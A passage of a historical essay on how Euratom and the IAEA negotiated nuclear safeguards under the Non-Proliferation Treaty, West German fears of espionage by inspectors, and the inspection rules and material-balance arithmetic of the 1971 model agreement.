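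It also became harder for Euratom to rely on disagreement between the superpowers. The Wilson Center's *European Commission to the Council of Ministers on the Russian Draft* (1967) summarises a memorandum of 13 September 1967, in which the Commission told the Council that the Soviet and American positions on inspection were gradually converging. Three weeks later Robert Schaetzel, the American ambassador to the European Communities, gave the Commission his government's case for the Soviet draft. In *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel* (1967), he accepted the draft because he believed it allowed the non-nuclear members to negotiate with the IAEA as a group and permitted a satisfactory form of verification. The draft mentioned neither Euratom nor the accountant idea, so he was asking the Commission to trust this interpretation.

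Bonn and Rome wanted more, and they got it when the allies moved the words "as set forth in an agreement" ahead of the reference to the IAEA's statute and safeguards system. Schrafstetter describes this as a slight shift of emphasis towards Euratom, but it gave Euratom a chance to include its own inspectors in the safeguards its members promised to accept. Moscow refused the change at first but accepted it at the end of 1967, after the United States made concessions on how long the treaty would last.

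### Signing without ratifying

Euratom had still not approved any text when the superpowers reported the treaty to the UN General Assembly in the spring of 1968, but its five non-nuclear members signed the treaty anyway. Luxembourg signed on 14 August 1968 and the Netherlands on 20 August, the same date that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Membership* (2015) gives for Belgium. Italy waited until 28 January 1969 and West Germany until 28 November 1969, a month after Brandt became chancellor. The three governments that had liked the September text thus signed before the two that had held out. Bunn mistakenly has all five signing on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened, and Fischer's 1973 explanation for the IAEA, *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, mistakenly puts all five in 1969.

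When they signed, all five declared that they would need a "verification agreement" between Euratom, its members and the IAEA, and that it must leave the rights and obligations of the Community and its members intact. They would not ratify until they had one. The threat was credible because delay did them little harm. No deadline applied until they ratified, and Euratom's inspectors were still at work in their plants.

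The IAEA needed Euratom's members. According to Fischer, the countries that joined the Euratom agreement had more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons. Without them, the new system would have left out most of the industry it was meant to cover, and other industrial countries would have had good reason to stay out too. Bunn says the threat of staying out also helped Euratom protect its position when the IAEA drew up the model agreement of 1971.

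Euratom's members were also under pressure to settle, West Germany most of all. Both superpowers wanted it to ratify soon because they saw its ratification as a condition for easing the Cold War in Europe. Brandt's government was trying to improve relations with Eastern Europe and did not want the treaty to hold this up. Threatening to delay ratification had been useful to West Germany in 1969, but by 1972 delay was beginning to harm its interests.

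### The French condition

Before the other five members could negotiate with the IAEA, they had to reach an agreement with France. Euratom could open talks only if all its members consented, and France asked to be exempted from Euratom's inspections in return.

France argued that it would be simpler if Euratom did not inspect French plants at all. Under a verification agreement, the IAEA would check Euratom's work, and Euratom would adapt its methods to suit the agency. Because Euratom also inspected civil plants in France, the IAEA would then influence inspections in a country that had not signed the treaty and had no obligations to the agency.

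In 1961 France had already refused to let Euratom's inspectors into any plant that made material for weapons, including the Marcoule reactors and the Pierrelatte enrichment plant. The Commission had argued that its control should continue until the material was specially prepared for military use. The new demand went further because it concerned the civil plants on which the idea of equal treatment depended.

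West Germany at first refused to exempt France from Euratom inspection, because the exemption would set back European integration and repeat inside the Community the inequality that the five disliked in the treaty. But France did not move, and West Germany decided that a lasting quarrel would harm integration more than the exemption would. It gave way, and France let the talks begin. France, which had no part in the treaty, had thus won a concession from a government that was itself holding out for concessions. Ozga notes that Euratom's safeguards eventually covered all civilian programmes, including the French one, so the exemption cannot have been both complete and permanent.

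### The agreement of 1973

Talks opened in November 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The parties signed it in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the Community, also signed and gave up their separate agreements with the IAEA. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193, sets out the terms. A protocol divides the inspection work between Euratom and the IAEA.

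| Task | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Plant design | Collects the information from operators | Examines it jointly with Euratom |
| Accounts | Collects operators' reports and keeps central accounts | Receives monthly reports of changes in stocks |
| Routine inspections | Carries them out | Attends some of them, and watches where watching is enough |
| Samples | Takes them from randomly selected batches | Normally takes its own from the same batches at the same time |
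| Inspection papers | Hands over working papers for inspections that the IAEA attended, and reports on the rest | Receives both |

Under the compromise in Article 3, the IAEA must apply its safeguards so that it can verify the "findings of the Community's system". This verification must include "independent measurements and observations" and take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is. Verifying findings came close to what Euratom wanted, since the IAEA would be checking the conclusions of Euratom's own inspectors. But the IAEA could also take its own measurements, so it was not limited to checking paperwork.

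The protocol narrows that right. IAEA inspectors must rely on watching Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve the purpose of the visit. They may do other things if the two organisations have listed them in advance, or if they find something essential and urgent that nobody could have foreseen. The organisations also agree how much inspection each will do at each plant, and in normal conditions the IAEA may not exceed its agreed amount. This limit applies only while Euratom delivers its reports and carries out its share of the inspections.

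The agreement also lets the Community object to any inspector the IAEA proposes, which partly addressed the fear of Soviet inspectors, though repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board. The IAEA may inspect nuclear material when a recipient in a member state unpacks it, unless it came from elsewhere in the Community. A shipment from France to West Germany would therefore not face the check that one from Canada might, which removed much of the threat to the common market.

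Euratom did not get a veto over the IAEA's findings. If the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its board can report this, ultimately to the UN Security Council. Either side can take most disputes to arbitration, but not a dispute over such a finding.

### How independent was the verification?

Fischer, whose employer had a stake in the answer, argued that the IAEA could reach its own conclusions with far less work than Euratom. The agency had to state how much material was unaccounted for in each part of a plant over a given period, and how accurate that figure was. Material unaccounted for is the difference between the stock recorded in the books and the stock inspectors find. At a fuel factory, the operator takes samples of the uranium, Euratom requires some of them to check the operator, and the IAEA takes duplicates of some of Euratom's. Fischer described the IAEA's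 sampling as a "thin" layer on top of Euratom's "fatter" one.

The IAEA can detect falsified results by checking only some of Euratom's samples, if it chooses them at random. For example, if Euratom has 100 samples and someone has falsified the results for ten by amounts large enough to measure, the IAEA has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten when it picks 20 at random and analyses the duplicates itself. If Euratom or the operator picks the 20, the chance could be zero. Fischer likewise required that the samples be purely random and that the IAEA be able to verify the operator's measurements as well as Euratom's. The protocol provides for random selection and requires Euratom to tell the IAEA in advance what items an inspection will cover, so that the agency can decide from its own sampling needs whether to attend.

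Reactors needed less direct inspection because inspectors could seal a reactor vessel between refuellings and use automatic cameras when the operator changed the fuel. Plants that handled material in bulk were harder to inspect, especially enrichment and reprocessing plants, where uranium or plutonium passes through as gas or liquid. At those plants, an inspector who only watched a colleague take a measurement would learn much less than one who took it himself.

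The two organisations argued for years about how to apply these terms. All five states ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975, and West Germany added a declaration, published by the United Nations, that nothing in the treaty could hamper European unification. The safeguards agreement did not take effect until 21 February 1977, the date the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor gives for Belgium. The European Commission (1979) described "lengthy and difficult discussions" with the IAEA that had ended in "delicate compromises", including "joint teams" of inspectors from both organisations. The Commission also reported that the old "rules and methods" were no longer usable as they stood. The protocol uses the same term for the formulas that set how much inspection each plant receives, and Fischer had said that these formulas played a crucial role in the agreement.

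This record suggests that observation alone did not satisfy the IAEA and that it had enough leverage to get more. It would hardly have needed years of argument to obtain papers that Euratom was already bound to hand over. But the IAEA still had to agree its role in each type of plant with Euratom, the organisation whose work it was checking. Its verification was real, but less independent than its inspection of countries it dealt with directly.

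The arrangement also did not end the duplication that Euratom had complained of in 1967, because joint teams still put two sets of inspectors in the same plant. In April 1992 Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which they would share equipment and laboratories and try to avoid sending two inspectors to do work that one could do.

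## Why did West Germany fear industrial espionage, and was the fear justified?

Apart from the dispute over whether Euratom or the IAEA would send the inspectors, some West Germans worried about the inspectors' nationality. The IAEA recruited its staff from its member states, including the Soviet Union and its allies, so a Soviet engineer might inspect a West German plant under Article III. The Soviet Union kept its own plants closed, so no West German inspector could visit them in return.

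### What the critics feared

The argument peaked in mid-February 1967, when the American embassy in Bonn considered "raging" a fair word for it. On 1 March, the State Department's head of intelligence surveyed the objections for Dean Rusk in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967). The survey attributed the fear of espionage to Erik Blumenfeld, a Christian Democratic (CDU) member of parliament; Guttenberg, a deputy from the CDU's Bavarian sister party, the CSU; and various scientists. They expected inspectors from communist countries to use their access to steal nuclear technology. Hughes did not say which technology, but the obvious targets were reactor designs and methods of enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel.

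Werner Marx, a CDU defence expert, worried instead that Moscow could hamper West German research and industry without stealing anything, by claiming that a civil project was secretly meant to arm the country.

People often mixed up these two complaints with a third, that the treaty would deprive West Germany of technology. Fritz Berg, the president of the Federation of German Industry, feared this, as did Ludwig Erhard, the former chancellor, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who told CDU members of parliament on 21 February that the draft would harm industry and research. Willy Brandt and Helmut Schmidt, leading Social Democrats (SPD) who supported the treaty in principle, raised the same concern. They were thinking of the know-how that nuclear powers gained from making weapons, and Brandt also mentioned nuclear explosions for digging canals, which the treaty would forbid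 West Germany to carry out for itself. Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert, told a cabinet committee that West German research could manage without the "spin-off" from weapons work, and most of the ministers were reportedly relieved.

Hughes did not connect any of these people with the fear of spies. The treaty certainly alarmed industry, but Berg's alarm is not evidence that manufacturers expected inspectors to steal their secrets.

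### What Washington offered in reply

American and other Western officials told the West Germans that a country could reject any particular inspector, and that inspection procedures left no room for espionage. Countries did have the right to reject inspectors, but a government that turned down every Soviet candidate would in effect be rejecting a nationality, and another member of the IAEA might complain that it was obstructing the agency. Under the Euratom agreement of 1973, repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board, where the Soviet Union had a seat.

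Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission returned from technical talks in West Germany in early March 1967 convinced that Bonn would accept IAEA inspection if Washington dealt with certain objections. He proposed that the United States confirm in writing that the IAEA's existing rules did not oblige West Germany to accept Soviet inspectors, and promise its support if anyone in the agency challenged a refusal. Fisher passed the plan on to Rusk. It would have given Bonn a political guarantee without changing the treaty, so Moscow would not have had to agree to it. Whether Washington ever gave the promise in writing is unclear.

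Fisher hoped his proposed statement of purpose would also help. He told Rusk that the West Germans feared the existing draft could become a basis for "communist espionage or for interference in peaceful industrial endeavors". With a stated purpose, a plant manager could refuse an inspector's questions about production costs or the chemistry of a coating because they had nothing to do with diversion. The final treaty kept a purpose clause.

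A purpose clause would not stop a determined spy, who would be breaking the rules anyway. It did not address Marx's fear either, since the clause allows inspectors to look into an allegation that a civil project hid a weapons programme. But Moscow did not need inspectors to make such allegations, and had accused West Germany of nuclear ambitions for years. An IAEA finding that no material was missing would have given Bonn a better answer than its own denials.

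Other changes reduced what inspectors would have reason to see. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a State Department briefing for President Johnson's trip to Konrad Adenauer's funeral, wrote that most of the recent changes to the draft were direct responses to West German requests. The 17 April draft applied safeguards to nuclear material instead of to all peaceful nuclear activities. It also required that safeguards avoid hampering economic development, and it endorsed the use of instruments at strategic points. Such instruments could measure the uranium entering and leaving a hall without recording how the machines inside worked.

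West Germany also got rid of the "guillotine", the automatic switch to IAEA safeguards. On 19 April it proposed a sentence that kept the three-year deadline for Euratom and the agency to agree but set no consequence for missing it. The United States accepted the sentence at a NATO meeting the next day.

American officials told the West Germans that the Soviet Union had no objection to dropping the safeguards article. Dropping it would have ended the fear of communist inspectors, but the reassurance was odd because the United States wanted to keep the article.

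### Was espionage the real objection?

Hughes thought that the technical objections were compelling to those who made them but did not "reach to the heart" of the opposition. He put political and military grievances first. Many West Germans suspected that Washington had made a deal with Moscow behind their backs. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, asked how the United States could want to sign a treaty with "so overt an anti-German purpose". Many also believed that the treaty would make West Germany permanently inferior to Britain and France. Others objected that it would rule out a European nuclear force, in which West Germany might one day have a share, or nuclear-armed defences against missiles.

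Malin's explanation in April was narrower. He thought all the difficulties came from an "unspoken consideration", a reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, but some critics did not want to repeat the promise to Moscow. Building a weapon was a practical option. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, a 1966 US intelligence estimate found that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years.

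Good evidence supports Hughes's view. The treaty's most powerful opponent was Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the CSU, who had been defence minister until 1962. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967), written on 15 February at the height of the debate, he refused to consent to the treaty under any circumstances. Without mentioning inspectors or spies, he argued that it would make Germany the object of a "super-cartel of the world powers", end the prospect of European unification and destroy what remained of the spirit of NATO.

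Removing the safeguards article would not have satisfied the opponents either. Schnippenkoetter, the disarmament commissioner who had wanted safeguards left out, also objected that the treaty would prevent a European nuclear force. Hughes reported that as many as 70 CDU and CSU members of parliament would vote against the treaty even if the Americans changed parts of it.

On 8 April Hughes (1967) went further in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He suspected that Bonn was trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame, and he listed industrial espionage among the issues it was using to confuse matters. West German documents published later partly support him. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes a group of officials, called "fundamentalists" by their critics, who wanted to keep West Germany out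 of the treaty. They avoided saying so and instead asked what a "good" treaty would look like, implying that nobody could achieve one. Raising one reasonable-sounding objection to inspection after another would have suited this tactic.

But Hughes was guessing at motives that he called largely unstated, and he worked for a government that wanted the treaty. In April he admitted that he had no direct evidence of a decision to wreck the treaty, and that some West German points were "partially legitimate". In *The Long Shadow of the Past*, Schrafstetter calls the concerns about civil nuclear programmes "very legitimate", because many other non-nuclear states shared them. She argues that nationalist rhetoric, such as calling the treaty "a Versailles of cosmic dimension", made these criticisms less persuasive.

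Hughes's own count of opinion in parliament also suggests that industrial worries mattered more than he acknowledged. Most CDU members and a minority of the SPD hoped for assurances that the treaty would not damage West Germany's position as an industrial power. These members, whom the Americans could still win over, needed a different answer from the one that might have satisfied Strauß.

So Hughes was probably right about the treaty's determined enemies and less right about the waverers. But protection from espionage was a small part of what either group wanted. In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), the bill to approve ratification, the government recalled the four tests that Brandt had set for the treaty on 27 April 1967. The treaty should leave peaceful nuclear energy unhindered, be clearly linked to disarmament, protect West Germany's security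 and not impede European unification. A West German memorandum earlier that month had asked for safeguards that did no economic harm, which would cover theft by inspectors, but neither list mentioned spying.

### Has an inspector ever stolen a commercial secret?

There seems to be no well-documented public case since 1970 of an IAEA inspector stealing a company's secrets or passing them to a competitor. In the best-known theft of European nuclear technology, Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. He had seen them as an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, not as an inspector.

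Confidential information does leak from the IAEA, but the known leaks involve governments' secrets. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document about Iran's alleged work on nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a research institute in Washington, officials of a member state had leaked it, not inspectors. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, accused Western countries of using safeguards to get into the "national security domain" of weaker states. Blumenfeld and Guttenberg had made a similar accusation against the Soviet bloc in 1967. In 2013 someone gave the media the agency's full safeguards report for 2012, which normally goes only to member states, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

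Iran has made a more serious charge, that breaches at the IAEA exposed information that others later used to sabotage inspected plants. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), published in September 2026 by Iran's official news agency, IRNA, reported the government's claim. That government is in open conflict with the IAEA, and Iran had itself obtained confidential IAEA documents by June 2025. If true, the claim would show that information given to inspectors can reach a hostile state, which was part of what the West Germans feared, though it would not be a case of industrial espionage.

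The lack of a known case of commercial espionage is only weak evidence that inspectors did not spy. A company may never find out that a visitor memorised a design, and if it does, it may not want its customers to know. The IAEA would also have good reason to handle the matter quietly. West Germany never had the arrangement it feared, because by the time IAEA safeguards began there under the treaty in 1977, it was possible to object to individual inspectors, and Euratom's staff worked alongside the agency's. The critics may have exaggerated the danger, or the precautions may have worked. The fear was plausible in 1967, when nobody had experience of Soviet inspectors in Western factories, but no public evidence has confirmed it.

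### How West Germany came to sign and ratify

The treaty divided the "grand coalition" of the CDU, CSU and SPD that had governed West Germany since December 1966. On 11 January 1967 the cabinet agreed in principle not to oppose the treaty, but Strauß would not accept it. He called it a "super Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which the wartime allies discussed the future of Germany and Eastern Europe. He also urged Kiesinger to persuade Charles de Gaulle, the French president, to oppose a West German signature so that Bonn would not take the blame. Kiesinger refused.

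Brandt, then foreign minister, wanted a treaty that was linked to disarmament and left civil nuclear energy alone, with binding interpretations of its disputed terms. The United States supplied six interpretations, which stated, among other things, that the treaty did not affect NATO's nuclear planning and that a future European federal state could inherit the nuclear status of France or Britain. Washington showed them to the Soviet Union on 28 April 1967, and Moscow received them without comment. Bonn had asked for more than this, since it wanted the Soviet Union to commit itself.

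Two weeks after the treaty opened for signature, Brandt urged Kiesinger to sign by early autumn. In *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, Brandt (1968) argued that others would regret hesitation by India, Japan or Sweden without thinking worse of them, but that West German hesitation would revive old suspicions in the East and in parts of the West. He also thought nobody would stand by West Germany if it held out.

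Little of the letter was about inspection. Brandt noted that the European Commission had recommended a reservation about a verification agreement, and Euratom's members later made that reservation when they signed. On 31 July the five agreed to hold back ratification, so West Germany could sign without admitting any new inspectors.

Kiesinger still put off the decision. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 sharpened the disagreement, and he asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign. Grewe replied that NATO would be better off if the treaty failed, and that West Germany could survive the crisis if its own refusal caused it. Schnippenkoetter expected little real damage. Strauß told CSU colleagues that he would end their parliamentary partnership with the CDU if the government was prepared to sign.

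The national election in autumn 1969 gave Kiesinger another reason to delay signing the treaty. The far-right National Democratic Party, which opposed the treaty, had done well in elections since 1966. Schrafstetter found that the CDU and CSU expected to lose a significant number of votes to it if the government signed before the election. But a government study warned that more gains for the far right, together with a refusal to sign, could isolate West Germany completely.

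The election of 28 September 1969 broke the deadlock. Brandt became chancellor in a coalition with the liberal FDP, and the CDU and CSU went into opposition. On 12 November they challenged the new government over the treaty in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, according to the Bundestag's *10. Sitzung* (1969). West Germany signed the treaty in London, Moscow and Washington on 28 November. It set out its conditions in a declaration and in a note to every government with which it had diplomatic relations.

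The government waited for Euratom's agreement with the IAEA before it asked parliament to approve ratification. In the bill, which Brandt sent to the Bundestag in September 1973, the government claimed credit for the principle of strategic points, the treaty's protection of peaceful nuclear energy and an inspection article that Euratom could accept. It also mentioned other countries' political expectations of West Germany.

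The Bundestag's *81. Sitzung* (1974) records the long debate of 20 February 1974, in which Alois Mertes, who had been among the "fundamentalists" in the Foreign Office, spoke for the opposition. In roll-call votes, the Bundestag approved the treaty by 355 to 90 and the inspection agreement with the IAEA unanimously. The difference fits Hughes's judgment of 1967, but by 1974 the agreement had met many of the complaints about inspection, so the votes cannot show how much those complaints had mattered at the start.

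West Germany ratified more than a year later. The Commission had favoured a joint deposit by Euratom's members as early as 1968, and all five deposited their ratifications together on 2 May 1975.

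## What were inspectors allowed to see under the 1971 model agreement?

Article III obliged non-nuclear states to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, but when the treaty took effect in March 1970 nobody had written one. Plant managers could not yet know which rooms inspectors might enter, which papers they might read or how often they would come. The IAEA's existing rules, INFCIRC/66, dealt with single projects and did not fit a country's whole nuclear industry.

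### The committee of 1970–71

In April 1970 the IAEA's board created a Safeguards Committee open to every member state. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), nearly 50 states took part, and the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971. It settled every difficult point by consensus. The treaty's first deadline, for opening talks, was 1 September 1970, so the board could not wait for a complete text. A note to the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Guidelines for Safeguards Agreements under Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1971) records that on 28 July the board authorised the director general to start using the committee's first results.

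Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, described the bargaining positions soon afterwards in *Safeguards*, a set of personal accounts by five negotiators (Ungerer 1971). He distinguishes four groups. States that had ratified but had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result, and some others would have been content to apply the existing rules. States with large industries had signed but would not ratify until the safeguards satisfied them, and those outside Euratom wanted the same treatment as its members. States outside the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it.

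Ungerer thought that failure in Vienna would have made ratification difficult or impossible for several countries, so the industrial states could hold out for better terms.

The board approved the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, in April 1971. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is a corrected reprint. The agreement has 116 numbered paragraphs: 26 on general rights and duties, 71 on procedures and 19 definitions. Most begin "The Agreement should provide" because the text is an instruction to negotiators and binds a state only after that state signs an agreement based on it.

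Peter Kelly, the British delegate, recalled that the delegates settled many disputes in the lounge and in nearby restaurants, and that they finished by singing a "Safeguards' Song" with the chorus "We Agree!" Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, however, wrote in the same collection that people sometimes had different understandings of what they had agreed to put in the document. The IAEA and each state would negotiate much of the detail separately, in "subsidiary arrangements" (paragraph 39).

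### Strategic points and the work at Karlsruhe

The treaty's preamble endorsed the use of instruments at "strategic points", but did not explain where these points would be or how many a plant needed. The physicist Wolf Häfele and his colleagues at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany worked on both questions. Their main reports gave the phrase a technical meaning, but came out a year after it entered the drafts of 1967, so they are not evidence that the idea began in Karlsruhe.

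Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele (1968), in *On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy*, began from the difficulty of finding bomb factories. If inspectors could easily detect a weapons plant, they could look for one and leave civil industry alone. The three thought detection virtually impossible, so inspectors would have to watch the material instead and make sure that whatever was in civil use stayed there. They proposed three measures, in this order:

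1. Containment. If fuel can enter and leave a reactor building through only one door, an inspector need only watch the door.
2. Measuring the flow at strategic points. Reprocessing plants and fuel factories handle liquids and powders, which are easier to remove unnoticed, so inspectors must also measure what goes in and out.
3. Taking stock. Small measurement errors add up, so from time to time the operator has to establish how much material is really there, for instance when he washes out a reprocessing plant.

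The most important strategic point was probably the tank at the entrance to a reprocessing plant, where used fuel dissolves in acid. Until then, inspectors had estimated a reactor's plutonium from its power output. To estimate it to within 1 or 2 per cent, they would have needed almost every detail of the reactor's design and operation. Measuring the plutonium in the tank made those details unnecessary, provided the fuel reached it.

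Gmelin and colleagues also argued that keeping inspectors out of the inner plant mattered commercially. They considered a planned 1,000-megawatt fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it burns. They calculated that if making its fuel cost $130 a kilogram instead of $100, electricity would cost an extra hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Over thirty years that came to $21 million, or $8.6 million at the start of the plant's life after discounting at 7 per cent. Rival bids for a $100 million plant usually differed by no more than about $5 million, so a manufacturer could lose an order over the increase. The calculation shows that even a small rise in cost would matter. It doesn't show whether inspectors would raise the cost of making fuel by anything like 30 per cent, a question in which West German industry had an obvious interest. Staff of Siemens and AEG helped write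 a companion study, Gupta, Eitz and colleagues (1969), in *Safeguarding Fissile Material Flow at Strategic Points in Power Reactors*.

The group also worked for the IAEA. It presented the reactor study to an IAEA panel in Vienna in September 1968, and *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant* (Hagen, Nentwich and colleagues, 1970) reported research done under a contract with the agency. The report came out in April 1970, the month the board created the committee. The IAEA had therefore paid for some of the research that supported West Germany's position.

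The model agreement left out one Karlsruhe proposal. Häfele and his colleagues complained that existing safeguards were "open ended" because no authority had defined how much certainty was enough. They wanted a rule such as "the material balance is closed within 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence", though they offered those numbers only as an illustration. Paragraph 28 instead sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of material, without specifying the number of kilograms or days.

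### From the state's books to the inspector's visit

Paragraph 7 of the model agreement requires each state to run a national system that accounts for all its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings, partly through independent measurements. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, another of the five negotiators, explained that if the IAEA kept the basic accounts itself, it would need far more staff and would intrude further into the plants. But a judgement that nobody had diverted material still needed evidence beyond the inspected state's word. Euratom already had a system of this kind, and the model agreement met other countries' demand for equal treatment by giving them a similar position.

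Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial report listing all material under safeguards (paragraph 62). It must also supply design information about each plant, including its purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the route the material takes, and the operator's methods of measuring and recording the material (paragraph 43). The IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs. If the state considers a drawing particularly sensitive, IAEA staff must be prepared to study it on the state's premises and leave it there (paragraph 8). Inspectors may visit the plant to check the design information (paragraph 48).

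The IAEA uses a plant's design to define "material balance areas". An area may be a whole plant or part of one, as long as someone can measure all the material that enters and leaves it and establish the stock inside when necessary. The state can ask for a special area around any process step that involves a commercial secret (paragraph 46), so that inspectors can compare what goes in with what comes out without learning what happens in between.

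For each area, the operator keeps accounts and operating records for at least five years. The state reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking (paragraphs 53 and 63). If the state believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of nuclear material, it must report this without delay (paragraph 68).

Inspectors then compare the reports with the records and the records with the material. They may watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates of the samples, check the instruments and use their own equipment (paragraphs 74 and 75). They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, and the state can send someone to accompany them (paragraphs 87 and 89). Where they may go depends on the kind of inspection.

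| Inspection | Purpose | Access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the initial report and later changes; check exports and imports | Wherever the report or an inspection indicates nuclear material, until the strategic points are fixed; places notified for exports and imports | One week; 24 hours for exports and imports |
| Routine | Check reports against records; verify the material; look into unexplained differences | Strategic points and records only | 24 hours for plutonium and for uranium above 5 per cent; one week for most other plants; some visits unannounced |
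| Special | Check a report of a possible loss, or obtain information that routine inspection has not supplied | Further places and information, with the state's agreement | As soon as possible after consulting the state |

The negotiators differed on how strategic points were chosen. Kratzer wrote that the IAEA selected them in advance, while Ungerer wrote that the state and the IAEA defined them jointly. Both accounts had a basis in the text. Under paragraph 46, the IAEA uses the design information to select the points, but under paragraph 76, inspectors may go only to the points listed in the subsidiary arrangements, which need the state's agreement.

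Several clauses addressed the fear that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The IAEA must still protect confidential information, as the 1965 rules required, and may pass details only to its board and to staff who need them for their work (paragraph 5). It must tell the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse (paragraph 85). The state may also withdraw its consent later. It need not give a reason, though repeated refusals can go to the board, as under Euratom's agreement (paragraph 9). I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet governor on the IAEA's board, praised the protection of industrial and commercial interests, although Soviet plants were exempt from inspection and some West Germans wanted to keep Soviet inspectors out.

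### A material balance

Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the most important safeguard, and it uses simple arithmetic. Take an illustrative plant that receives 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year. It starts the year with 100 kilograms, ships 990 and finds 104 in stock at the end:

Opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

100 + 1,000 − 990 − 104 = 6 kilograms

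If a plant's records show 110 kilograms of nuclear material but measurements find 104, the missing six could have been smuggled out, but they are more likely to be stuck in the pipes, lost in the waste or the result of measurement error.

If the plant can measure its yearly throughput to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 10 kilograms, so the six missing kilograms could be measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so the books could balance even in a year when someone had taken that much.

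If the 10 kilograms are one standard deviation, the result will be within 10 kilograms of zero in about two-thirds of the years when nothing is taken. An inspector who accepts a false alarm in one such year out of twenty has to set the alarm at about 16 kilograms. Removing 8 kilograms would then trigger it only about one time in five. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, someone would have to take about 33 kilograms, enough for four bombs. For the IAEA to detect 8 kilograms with the same confidence, the plant would have to measure its throughput to within about a quarter of 1 per cent.

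This example treats the 1 per cent as a single error that affects the whole year's plutonium, as a wrongly calibrated tank might. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the total uncertainty is much smaller. Von Baeckmann, Gmelin and colleagues (1968), in *Fissile Material Flow Control at Strategic Points in a Reprocessing Plant*, simulated a run of 1,050 kilograms of plutonium in which each measurement at the entrance had a 1 per cent error. They put the total uncertainty at 6.8 kilograms for four standard deviations, or 1.7 kilograms for one, so the loss of 8 kilograms would have stood out clearly. The entrance contributed most of the uncertainty, mainly because it is hard to measure the volume of a highly radioactive solution. The simulation assumed normally distributed errors that shrank as the number of samples grew, but taking more samples does not reduce the error from a tank that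 always reads 1 per cent high.

An inspector can get a more accurate result by dividing the plant into smaller areas. Von Baeckmann and colleagues suggested another strategic point after the chemical stage that separates plutonium from uranium and most of the radioactive waste. After that stage, operators can measure plutonium to within about 0.2 per cent, and a thief can also handle it more easily. But each extra point takes the inspector further into the plant. Häfele's group proposed adjusting the distance between strategic points, starting with the entrances and exits and adding points inside only when they were needed to reach the required accuracy. Since the model agreement set no required accuracy, each negotiation had to settle how far inside the inspectors could go.

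### The ceiling on inspection

The committee did put a number on the inspectors' time. Paragraph 80 sets the maximum routine inspection for a year in man-days, a man-day being one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours. A man-year is 300 man-days. The formula for a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, is

30 × √E man-days

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram, so E is 1,000 for the plant above. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, and the ceiling is 949 man-days, or 3.2 man-years. For a plant of this type the ceiling cannot fall below 1.5 man-years, which is 450 man-days. This minimum matters only when E is less than 225.

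A power reactor gets one-sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days, however large it is.

| Plant | E (effective kg) | Calculation | Yearly ceiling (man-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | Any amount above 5 | 300 ÷ 6 | 50 |
| Plant handling 100 kg of plutonium a year | 100 | 30 × √100 = 300, raised to the minimum | 450 |
| Plant handling 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 1,000 | 30 × √1,000 | 949 |
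| Fuel factory handling 1,000 tonnes of 3 per cent uranium a year | 900 | 300 ÷ 3 + 0.4 × 900 | 460 |

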